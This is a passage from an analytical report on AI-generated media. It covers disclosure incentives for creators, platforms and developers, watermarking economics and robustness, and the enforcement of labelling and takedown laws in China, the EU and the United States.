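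The comparison with tobacco is weaker in other respects. A tobacco company loses a customer whenever its prevention advertising works, but TikTok loses little if users learn to recognise a fake. Generated media also has many harmless uses, so campaigns don't need to persuade people to give it up. TikTok hands much of the work to outside groups, some of which have their own reputations to protect. Independent researchers found the tips Facebook wrote useful, which is evidence that industry lessons can work. The tobacco record is therefore a reason to demand independent tests of AI campaigns, but it doesn't predict how they will turn out.

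### What 200 million views might achieve

A rough estimate of a campaign's benefit is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the share who finish the lesson, the gain in accuracy, and the share of that gain that lasts. No campaign has published all four numbers, so the figures below combine TikTok's view counts with results from the experiments.

Treat each of TikTok's 200 million views as a different person. For the share who finish, one stand-in is Müller and Choong's game, where 136 of 1,768 players (7.7%) reached round 50. For the gain, take the 13 points from Geissler and colleagues' best lesson, and for the share that lasts, the 38% that remained after two weeks. If each person who finished then saw one deepfake image, the calculation would be

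200,000,000 × 0.077 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 760,000.

The campaign would lead to about 760,000 additional correct judgements, or one for every 260 views. Each would cost about $5 if TikTok has spent the full $4 million. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption changed | People reached | Share who finish | Extra fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | 7.7% | 760,000 |
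| Each person watched four videos | 50 million | 7.7% | 190,000 |
| Half of viewers finish, as short videos may allow | 200 million | 50% | 4.9 million |
| None of the gain lasts | 200 million | 7.7% | 0 |

The last row is possible because the difference after two weeks was not statistically significant. The 13-point gain is also a high estimate, since Geissler and colleagues paid people to read five illustrated tips, while many of TikTok's partner videos teach people about AI in general. But the estimates could be too low, because people see more than one fake and a campaign that repeats its lessons could keep more of the gain.

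The estimate leaves out genuine photos mistaken for fakes. Two weeks after the lesson, people who had seen the illustrated tips recognised genuine photos 1.5 percentage points less often than the untrained group, a difference that could easily be chance. If it is real, and the 15.4 million people who finish each see ten genuine photos for every fake, they would wrongly reject about 2.3 million more genuine photos, three times the number of extra fakes they recognise. TikTok could settle much of this by showing the hub's tips to a random half of the users who search for AI terms, then later testing both halves on real and generated clips.

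## Why creators, platforms and developers disclose or do not

Even trained viewers miss many fakes, so viewers depend on someone else to tell them that AI made a post. The creator, the platform and the developer of the AI tool could each do this, but they usually have something to lose. Creators can lose likes, platforms can lose viewing time, and developers can lose customers to rivals that leave their output unmarked. The larger these losses, the less companies and creators will disclose voluntarily, and the stricter a law has to be.

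### What a label costs a creator

The best evidence comes from Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), who studied engagement with TikTok posts after the platform began to require disclosure of AI use, and ran eight experiments to find out what caused the results. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* in the newsletter Science Says. Posts with a disclosure got 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

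Viewers felt 14.5% less connected to the creators of labelled posts, partly because they thought the creators had put in less effort. They did not think the posts were worse, and a general dislike of AI did not explain the loss. The loss disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounds demanding to use, such as Photoshop's neural filters. Creators can therefore reduce the loss by describing their work, which a platform's standard label does not do.

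Two online experiments from Copenhagen Business School found much larger losses. For *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026), Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed 325 people in one experiment and 371 in the other Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table below gives the falls in emotional engagement, compared with the human-created label, that Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*.

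| Type of post | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | About 24 percentage points lower | About 46 points lower |
| Informative, such as an explanation of a product | About 13 points lower | About 27 points lower |

The experiments measured what people reported after looking at a label, but many TikTok users scroll past without noticing one. If one viewer in five noticed the label and those viewers engaged 35% less, average engagement would fall by 7%, so the two sets of results may be compatible. If so, creators will lose more engagement as platforms make labels easier to see.

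Evidence on whether labels reduce engagement is mixed. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites an experiment with 911 people in which labels helped viewers recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that the research company MediaScience tested four ways of labelling video advertisements and found no loss on any measure. But *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* (2025) reports that researchers at New York University and Emory University found that a label cut clicks by 31.5%. Without a label, advertisements made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than human-made ones. If both figures apply to the same advertisements, labelling would turn that 19% gain into a loss of about 18% (1.19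 × 0.685 = 0.82).

### Why labelled posts can still do better

*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a study of an online video platform, seems to point the other way. It compared categories where generated videos were common with categories where they were rare, before and after the platform introduced a disclosure policy. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of platform-wide changes. Generated videos got fewer plays and likes after the policy began, but labelled ones got more engagement than unlabelled ones.

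Creators faced a similar rule when the US Federal Trade Commission introduced a disclosure policy in September 2017 covering affiliate links, which pay the creator a commission when a viewer buys the product. Researchers examined 4,179 YouTube reviews of technology products and found that engagement fell overall after the policy took effect, according to Gies College of Business (2026). But affiliate videos that disclosed the link had higher engagement than those that did not.

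Neither result shows that a given creator would gain by disclosing. Creators who follow the rules may also be more experienced, more popular or better at making videos, a problem Li and colleagues say they have not yet addressed. The experiments avoid it by showing people the same post with different labels, and in most of them the label reduces engagement. The platform data may still reflect an effect that the experiments leave out, since viewers who know that a disclosure rule exists may distrust posts that look generated and carry no label.

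### The cost of being found out

Creators can do well using AI without disclosing it. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analyses a large set of LinkedIn posts, using software that detects AI-assisted writing. The main result, stated in the title, may not be causal, because people who already had successful accounts may have been quicker to take up AI. Still, a writer who gets more engagement with AI and would get less with a label has a clear reason not to disclose it.

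Writers who don't disclose their use of AI risk losing readers' trust if readers find out later. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), 1,500 people read public health messages written by AI. Telling them so at the start made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but they trusted the institution as much as before. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source much less. Readers of these professionally written messages did not suspect AI on their own, so its use could stay hidden if nobody revealed it.

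*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), a similar experiment with 997 people, found that an AI byline at the top of a news story did not significantly reduce its credibility, but revealing the use of AI later did. Concealing AI use therefore benefits a creator as long as nobody discovers it, and the decision to disclose depends largely on the chance of discovery.

### A model of the choice

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents an economic model of whether creators disclose their use of AI. Each creator makes one post, by hand or with AI, and shares the revenue with the platform. A creator who uses AI can disclose it or conceal it. The platform chooses whether to require disclosure and how heavily to punish concealment.

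| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Value of an AI post to viewers, when a human-made post is worth 1 |
| c | Cost of making a post by hand |
| δ | Share of that cost that remains with AI, so δ = 0.2 means AI saves four-fifths |
| f | Share of an AI post's value that remains once viewers see a label |
| β | Chance that the platform's software classifies a post correctly |
| k | Share of the remaining value left after viewers learn that the creator hid the use of AI |
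| p | Penalty for a creator caught concealing |
| r | Platform's share of the revenue |

When the platform requires disclosure, the creator's expected earnings are:

- (1 − r) − c for a post made by hand
- (1 − r)fv − δc for an AI post that the creator discloses
- (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc for an AI post that the creator conceals

A concealed post earns its full value v if the software misses it. If the software catches it, viewers discount the post for being AI and again for the deceit, and the platform adds its penalty. The production cost is the same for both kinds of AI post, so disclosure pays when

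f > [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)].

In the paper's numerical example, the software is right 60% of the time (β = 0.6) and viewers take a further 20% off the value of a post when they learn of the deceit (k = 0.8). With no penalty from the platform, creators will disclose their use of AI if a labelled post keeps at least 77% of its value. If their audiences mind AI more than that, they will either conceal it or make the post by hand.

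### How likely detection has to be

To deter concealment, enforcement has to make hiding the use of AI less profitable than disclosing it. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a post earns 100 without a label and 93 with one, in line with the loss of engagement on TikTok. If a creator conceals the use of AI and the platform catches it with probability q, the creator's expected earnings depend on the penalty for being caught.

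Suppose a post earns its creator 100 without a label and 93 with one, and the platform catches a missing label with probability q. If the platform merely adds the label when it catches the post, concealing earns 100 − 7q on average, so even perfect detection would only reduce it to the 93 earned by disclosing. If being caught instead halves the income from the post, concealing earns 100 − 50q on average, and disclosing earns more once q exceeds 14%.

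The chance of detection needed to make disclosure worthwhile rises quickly with the cost of the label. The 46% loss in the table below is taken from the largest fall in the Copenhagen experiments, which measured feelings about a post, not income.

| Loss of income from a label | Detection needed if being caught halves the income | Detection needed if being caught removes all of it |
|---|---|---|
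| 7% | 14% | 7% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 46% | 92% | 46% |

Creators whose audiences care most about a human presence are the hardest to persuade to disclose. An influencer who sells a personal connection will disclose only at a far greater risk of punishment than someone who posts product explanations.

Platforms probably catch about one in five deepfakes circulating on subjects such as war and politics, on a rough reading of the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. If a label reduced a creator's income by 7% and the penalty for being caught were half that income, this detection rate would be enough to make disclosure more profitable. But platforms often just label the posts they catch. YouTube, for example, adds a label automatically if the creator has not answered its question about AI and its software detects significant photorealistic AI use.

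A platform can make weak detection much more effective by penalizing the whole account. For a creator who posts 50 videos a month, each worth 100, disclosing on all of them might cost 350 a month. If a single detected concealment halved the month's income, the creator would lose 2,500. Concealing would then stop paying once the chance of being caught at least once passed 14%, which requires a detection rate of only about 0.3% per video.

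The same arithmetic makes false alarms more harmful. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos, an honest creator who posted 50 videos a month would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag each month. A platform could reasonably halve an account's income for this offence only if it relied on strong evidence, such as signed metadata or a watermark, or offered a quick and fair appeal.

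### When a platform gains from requiring disclosure

In Wu and colleagues' model, a platform earns a share of revenue, so it wants the posts that engage viewers most. Creators also care about cost. When AI is much cheaper than working by hand, some creators use it even though their audiences like the result less. The creator keeps the saving, but the platform shares the lost revenue. A disclosure rule discourages these creators from using AI by making viewers' dislike harder to avoid.

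If the platform's enforcement is strict enough to prevent all concealment, the platform gains from the rule when

|v − 1| < c(1 − δ)/(1 − r).

The left side is the difference in quality between AI and human posts. The right side is the creator's saving from AI, divided by the creator's share of the revenue. A rule therefore helps the platform when creators switch to AI mainly to save money, but harms it when AI posts are so much better that the platform wants more of them.

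The table below applies the formulas to the paper's example, in which the platform takes 30% of revenue, a human-made post costs half of what it earns, and β and k have the same values as before. It compares a platform that requires disclosure and sets the most profitable penalty with one that relies only on its detection software.

| AI quality and saving | Creators using AI, without the rule | Creators using AI, with the rule | Change in platform revenue | Change in creators' income after costs |
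|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as human work, saves a fifth of the cost | 24% | 14% | +0.7% | −2% |
| As good as human work, saves four-fifths | 95% | 57% | +15% | −20% |
| 50% better than human work, saves a fifth | 71% | 54% | −4% | −16% |

Creators as a group lose in all three cases, as Wu and colleagues prove they always do in this model. In the last case, about 21% of all creators still conceal their use of AI, because the platform would lose too much good content if it punished them harder. As AI improves further, the most profitable penalty falls to zero. Once AI posts are good enough, better detection software also reduces the platform's profit, because it labels more posts that viewers would otherwise enjoy. If the model is right, platforms will lose interest in enforcement as generated media becomes more convincing.

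Wu and colleagues' model assumes too large a loss from labelling. It treats the share of a post's value lost to a label as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average loss is half, whereas labels reduce engagement on TikTok by about 7%. If every creator lost 7% and the example's other values held, concealing would bring in about 85% of a post's full value and disclosing 93%, so everyone would disclose. But only about 10% of the AI-content accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed on TikTok labelled consistently. Either real creators run a much smaller risk by concealing than in the example, or they expect a label to reduce a post's value by far more than 7%.

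The model also leaves out harm to anyone except viewers who dislike a post. It counts a fake war video that engages people as good content, so the platform's best policy in the model can be bad for the public.

### What platforms earn from generated media

Creators who use AI give a platform more content. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The platform introduced its own generation tool in its Local Life channel in early 2024. Over the following year, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and generated videos made up about 30% of the channel's content. Daily spending on generated content reached $4 million across the platform.

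Viewers preferred videos made by people. In 47,288 matched pairs, the share of viewings that lasted beyond the platform's minimum was 7.6 percentage points lower for generated videos, and the share watched to the end was 2.7 points lower. But creators who started using the tool typically posted four more videos in two months, which can make up for the lower appeal of each video. They got about as many total views as similar creators who did not use it.

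The platform's recommendation system showed generated videos to fewer people than comparable human-made ones, and reduced their exposure further as more of them appeared. Viewers' average engagement stayed about the same. This suggests that a platform can protect its viewing time by adjusting what it recommends, without telling viewers which videos are generated. This kind of ranking reduces the reach of dull videos, but a convincing fake that holds people's attention would keep its reach.

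A version of the system that relied on feedback from all users showed fewer generated videos than one that relied on each person's own feedback. A platform's design choices therefore affect how much generated media people see, even if the platform has no policy on such media.

A label that reduces a video's revenue affects the platform as well as the creator, because they share that revenue. The platform probably loses less, since a viewer who skips a labelled video may simply watch the next one. Still, Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook, which lets them meet the rules with little risk that users will notice. Wessel said that by Meta's own figures only about 0.006% of users had engaged with its AI labels.

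YouTube announced in May 2026, in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, that labels on realistic AI content would appear directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. It also promised that a label alone would not change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. That promise removes one reason for creators to hide their use of AI, although viewers may still react to the label.

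Companies can label the output of their own generation tools with little risk of error. YouTube makes the label permanent on videos from its tools Veo and Dream Screen, and on files whose C2PA metadata shows that AI generated them entirely. Creators can still remove its less certain labels, which reflects the harm a wrong label can do. A creator whose genuine video is labeled as AI loses engagement and may move to another platform, while a missed fake usually does the platform no direct harm. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore set its software to miss many fakes to avoid wrongly labeling a few genuine videos.

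### Why developers hesitate to mark alone

Developers, unlike creators, can lose customers to a rival if they watermark their output. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) compares watermarking to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In an invented example, two developers each earn 100. If both watermark their output, public trust in AI tools rises and each earns 105. If only one does, some of its customers move to the other.

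| | Rival marks its output | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company marks its output | 105 | 90 |
| Company does not | 110 | 100 |

The company earns more by not marking its output, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so neither marks and each earns 100, when each would have earned 105 if both had marked. A fine of more than 10 for unmarked output would make marking the better choice in either case. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) also argues that the company that marks text pays for it, while much of the benefit goes to schools, publishers and others who check the text.

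OpenAI's handling of text fits this account closely. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported in August 2024 that the company had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text, and staff disagreed about whether to release the system. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* shows that the company began marking text only in response to the AI Act.

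OpenAI planned to limit its own text marking to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, while letting businesses that build on its models choose whether to turn marking on, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. When the detector is set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked text, it catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words). That falls to 17% if someone changes a quarter of the words. Every competitor in the EU has the same duty to mark text, so customers who dislike marks have fewer alternatives there.

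Other companies have gone further without losing their customers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks the text Claude produces on the web, in its coding tool and for businesses that build on its models, with no extra charge or delay. The watermark does not identify the customer. Google also watermarks text from Gemini. Watermarking does not noticeably harm ordinary prose, so the customers most likely to leave are those who need to hide their use of AI, such as students. A company that keeps these customers by leaving text unmarked profits from the concealment.

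Some users have a better reason to object. Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text. Someone who wrote an article and asked Claude to proofread or translate it could appear to have had AI write it. Releasing a public detector would expose students who cheated, but it would also subject these writers to unfair accusations.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, propose avoiding this conflict by using watermarks to estimate how common generated media is overall. They compare this to testing wastewater for disease, which shows how widespread an infection is without testing individuals. A streaming service, for example, could estimate how much of its music is generated without judging any single song. Because such an estimate exposes no one, users would have less reason to avoid tools that watermark their output. However, the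 estimate would not help someone judge whether a particular suspicious video is generated.

A company may also mark its output in a way that earns credit but achieves little. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that developers can improve their reputation by announcing a watermark while keeping its details secret, which leaves outsiders unable to check it. They tested Google's and Meta's published systems on just five items for each kind of media. The detectors found the marks in 9 of 10 original texts and sound clips, but in only 1 of 20 after paraphrasing, summarising, changing the speed or adding noise. For images and video, the detectors found the marks in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered copies. Text marks are weak partly because of a technical limit, so their failure is easier to excuse than an image mark's failure after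 ordinary compression would be.

Robust marks also cost the company money, because keeping its detector out of attackers' hands requires running a secure checking service for outsiders. Nemecek and colleagues add that government policy can change. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order that directed US agencies to develop marking standards, and a company that had invested in meeting them would have gained little.

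### Pressures in favour of disclosure

In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries that Sherlock Communications cites, 79% of people agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. But people who want labels in general still engage less with labelled posts, so creators who disclose get fewer likes. Disclosure does not always protect a brand from criticism either. In late 2025, the fashion house Valentino clearly disclosed that AI had made a handbag campaign, but its followers criticised it anyway because they associated the brand with human craft.

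Advertisers have more influence over platforms, because most platforms depend on advertising revenue, but they also use AI in their own campaigns. IAB (2026), the trade body for digital advertising, asks its industry to tell consumers about AI use only when it could mislead a reasonable person about authenticity, identity or representation. Its examples include entirely generated people, images and videos, and cloned voices of the dead. This standard is narrower than a duty to label everything, and it lets each advertiser judge what would mislead. It is consistent with the finding that labels on harmless, well-made advertisements may do advertisers little harm.

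Platforms can directly change what creators earn. Since July 2025, YouTube's rules on earning money have excluded "inauthentic" videos, meaning mass-produced or repetitive ones. This discourages the strategy that Shi and colleagues observed, in which creators make up for weaker videos by posting more. It does not reward disclosure, because labelled mass-produced videos earn nothing, while unlabelled videos that seem original still earn money. A platform that wanted honest labels could cut the revenue share of creators it catches concealing AI use. On the earlier figures, a cut of half for each detected post would be enough if the platform's software caught at least one in seven concealed posts.

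Fear of regulation seems to have influenced developers more than concern for their reputation, as OpenAI's delay in marking text suggests. However, OpenAI added signed metadata to its images before any law required it. People who buy images seldom need to hide where they came from, whereas many people who use ChatGPT for writing present the text as their own. Developers have voluntarily marked content first where doing so loses them the fewest customers.

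### Why honesty does not spread by itself

Economic theory suggests that disclosure should not require a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will reveal it, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

The argument works as follows for five artists whose pictures are 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% their own work, if viewers value human work and each artist can prove their share. If nobody discloses, viewers assume the average, 60%, so the artists at 100% and 80% gain by proving their shares. Viewers then know that the silent artists average 40%, so the artist at 60% discloses too. The average among those still silent falls to 30%, and the artist at 40% discloses. Viewers can then infer that the one remaining silent artist did 20% of the work. Economists call this process unravelling.

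Each step depends on conditions that are rarely met for generated media. Artists need a way to prove what they did, but only a few cameras and phones sign their pictures, and most platforms remove the evidence on upload. Proof must also take little money or effort. Above all, viewers must know that the artist could have disclosed, notice that they did not, and become sceptical as a result.

People often fail to draw that conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game, published in 2021, in which one player could reveal or hide a number and the other had to guess it. When the number was hidden, the other player guessed too high, so players gained by hiding bad numbers. The implied authenticity effect that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found is almost the reverse of unravelling, because not disclosing made posts more credible. The readers of AI-written health messages who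 suspected nothing also failed to draw the conclusion.

Unravelling was incomplete in the American market for salad dressing. The economist Alan Mathios studied dressings sold before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the change, nearly all the low-fat dressings had a label, but most of the fattiest did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once they had to be labelled, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about dressings without labels.

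Creators have more reason to disclose that a person made their work than that AI did, so a voluntary system is more likely to produce proof of human work from photographers, news agencies and artists than honest labels from people who post deepfakes. Such proof could help viewers, but only if they came to doubt media without it, which would be unfair to the many honest people whose cameras cannot supply it.

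### When industries police themselves

Companies can also agree to behave well together, which would solve the developers' dilemma if everyone kept the agreement. The best-known test is Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association adopted in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at first the association had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

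In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared similar plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to non-members.

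Programmes with real penalties have done better. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry schemes in 2003 and found that heavier polluters were no more likely than others to join a forestry scheme that expelled members for breaking its rules. The US nuclear industry is a stronger example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded an institute that inspects and grades every plant, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, described the companies as "hostages of each other", because another accident at any plant could have shut them all down. A government regulator could also act if a company ignored the institute.

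Generated media has few of these advantages. When a deepfake causes a scandal, viewers rarely know which tool made it, so the developer's reputation may not suffer. The makers of free models and obscure apps have no reputation to protect and can stay out of any agreement. The pledges that AI companies signed in 2023 and 2024 carried no penalties, like Responsible Care in its early years. Outsiders can check AI developers more easily than chemical companies, though, because they can test the products with an ordinary account. Regular public tests, with expulsion for companies that repeatedly fail, would bring a marking scheme closer to the programmes that worked. Even then, its members would lose some customers to tools outside the scheme, some of which let users pay to remove visible marks.

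## What happened where rules were enforced

China has enforced compulsory labels since September 2025, and the main European Union (EU) rules have applied since August 2026. The United States has enforced platforms' duty to remove intimate images since May 2026. In each case, companies added labelling tools, marks or reporting forms by about the date the law set. It is much less clear whether people now see fewer unlabelled fakes or whether fewer sexual deepfakes circulate.

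### Watermark-free files in China

Chinese toolmakers mark their output, but many customers don't want a visible label on their pictures. The rules let toolmakers leave it off on request if they keep a log and still include the hidden label.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes how ByteDance, which owns the video platform Douyin, uses this exemption differently across its products. Its short-video service, Dramart, points users to a watermark-free option and explains the legal duties that come with it. Dreamina, which makes images and videos, watermarks only free users' files. The rules do not forbid charging for watermark-free files, so someone who wants to deceive people can buy one from a company that obeys the law, although the log should help the authorities trace the buyer.

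ByteDance puts visible labels on the output of its Chinese products, but Seedance 2.0, a video tool it offers outside China, produces videos without watermarks by default. This difference is good evidence that ByteDance labels output in China more because of the law than by preference. People can reach Seedance 2.0 from China through a virtual private network and post its videos there.

### Missed videos and wrongly flagged artists

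Chinese platforms responded quickly to the labelling rules. Bilibili added a labelling tool in late August 2025, and Kuaishou and Douyin followed in September, according to Zhang in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*. Douyin also promised to add labels when creators failed to. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that viewers increasingly see a semi-transparent notice in the corner of Douyin videos and a notice in the title bar below the picture on Kuaishou.

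In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many generated videos without labels on the social platform Rednote. That month, Rednote said it would add missing labels itself and restrict the distribution of AI posts whose creators had not declared them, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). In early June, Zilan Qian, who wrote the analysis of China's labelling rules, still found many clearly generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat. Neither researcher published a count, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on Western platforms.

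Detection software also mistakes human work for AI output. Zhang reported soon after the rules began that platforms were flagging original paintings, articles and videos, then reducing their reach or removing them. Wrongly flagged artists therefore lose their audience as well as credit for their work. Some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove they work by hand. On Rednote and Weibo, people who write their own posts but follow a popular template also complain of being wrongly flagged.

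Both people who want to deceive and honest creators who fear being wrongly flagged have a reason to look for ways around detection. Free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and paid services on the shopping site Taobao remove visible watermarks. Some AI companies' watermark removers can erase the labels those companies add. Regulators have acted against such services, but the services remain easy to find.

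Regulators also have no numerical benchmark for judging a platform's detection software. The mandatory national standard fixes the height of the lettering on a label but sets no minimum share of generated posts that a platform must detect. Separate guidance on detection is vague and not binding. Qian concludes that regulators in practice tolerate some level of failure and use periodic campaigns to remind companies that they are being watched. The EU's code of practice refers to error rates but sets no thresholds for them either.

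### Campaign totals and daily uploads

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reports the total number of items removed and accounts penalised in its campaigns. The table below compares these totals with the 130 million videos that people upload to the Chinese internet each day. The figures come from Xiong, TechNode (2026), HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

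| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Items as a share of one day's video uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI, April to June 2025 | 960,000 | 3,700 | 0.7% |
| Unlabelled AI content, announced February 2026 | 543,000 | 13,421 | 0.4% |
| Misuse of AI applications, first phase, from April 2026 | More than 6 million | 26,000 | 4.6% |
| Misuse of AI applications, second phase, to 2 September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 4.3% |

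The regulator removed about 11.6 million items in the two phases of the latest campaign, which lasted about five months. That is roughly one item for every 1,700 videos uploaded in that time. The true proportion of videos removed is lower, because the removal totals also include other content, such as text and pictures.

These totals are weak evidence of how labelling was enforced. The 960,000 items date from before the labelling rules took effect, although older rules already required labels on some generated media. The 2026 campaigns targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, all of which can be unlawful even when correctly labelled. Only the February action was specifically about missing labels. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became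 compulsory. The regulator's examples were still invented stories, fake incidents and impersonations of public figures, so it seems unlikely to pursue a harmless cartoon for lacking a label.

Official counts also depend heavily on what officials include. Xiong reports 960,000 removals nationwide in the 2025 campaign but 25 million "intercepted" items in Zhejiang province alone. Zhejiang may have counted posts that software blocked before anyone saw them.

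Platforms act on a larger scale than the regulator when it suits their business. Rednote handled more than a million AI-related cases between January and April 2026. Over 800,000 were accounts that AI ran automatically, which Rednote considers a threat to a service built on contact between people. Nearly 150,000 were AI-generated fake posts, about one in 7,200 of all posts at Rednote's rate of over 9 million a day. No one knows how many fakes it missed. A platform that earns its money from the volume of traffic would have less reason to look for them.

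Chinese police deal with people who post fakes. In August 2026 they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). One man had posted an AI-made video of a car crash on Douyin, and another had made fake crash videos to attract followers. The police also punish false claims that a recording is fake, at least when they hurt a company. A third man had falsely claimed that a car company's genuine video of a car drifting was AI-generated. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

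### Europe's first four months

Neither the European Commission nor any national authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 of the AI Act by early December 2026. The article had applied for only four months, a short time to build a case, and many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would bring one. Before it took effect, experts warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026).

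Companies have changed their products. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark the text that Claude writes (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). OpenAI, which had long held back its text watermark, began marking text in the EU in October.

Most viewers would have noticed no difference when the transition for older tools ended on 2 December, because the marking duty concerns signals that software reads. Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can comply fully while someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because most people have no access to a detector. OpenAI offers a public checking tool, but few people will use it to check a friend's picture.

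Outsiders can now check compliance by repeating the test that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran in September, in which two of the files had only a visible logo. A tool that still adds only a logo would be an easy first case for a regulator, unless it also adds a hidden mark that outsiders can't detect.

Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) gives a baseline for visible labelling before the duty began. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it found across several platforms was visibly marked as synthetic. Health misinformation was the largest category and included videos in which AI avatars posed as doctors. Since 2 August, accounts that regularly earn money from such videos have had to label realistic ones. Repeating the study would give a better idea of whether they do so than the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which covered different material and included posts by private people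 whom the Act exempts.

### Removal in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule on 19 May 2026. It also opened a website for complaints. The week before enforcement began, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline (full list in FTC, 2026).

Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By 19 May it had found a way to report a sexual deepfake on every platform except Apple's App Store. Some of the methods were awkward to use. Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account, and Snap's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes. Victims who search the web for a form may first see advertisements for paid removal services.

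Before the law took effect, researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere posted AI-generated nude images on X and reported them in two ways (Hindi, 2026). X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours, but removed none of the 25 reported under its own policy on non-consensual nudity within three weeks. X could evidently delete images quickly when it had a legal reason to. It introduced new reporting tools on the day the 48-hour duty began, according to Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced* (2026). Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since, so it is unclear whether X now treats nudity reports as promptly as copyright claims.

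The FTC has mostly issued warnings. It wrote to 12 "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, because they seemed to have no way for victims to request removal. It threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but said the letters were not a formal finding that the companies had broken the law. In late September, it was still asking victims to report platforms that ignored them (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have sued a platform yet. Omny Miranda Martone of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association told Axios that an "egregious" number of posts on a specialised website would be the kind of case to prompt a lawsuit (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026).

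Prosecutors have gone further than the FTC. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, reports that federal authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two websites that distributed sexual deepfakes. In April, James Strahler became the first person convicted under the Act, after pleading guilty to publishing such images. He had more than 24 AI platforms on one phone and also harassed victims by phone and text message.

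### Where the posters went

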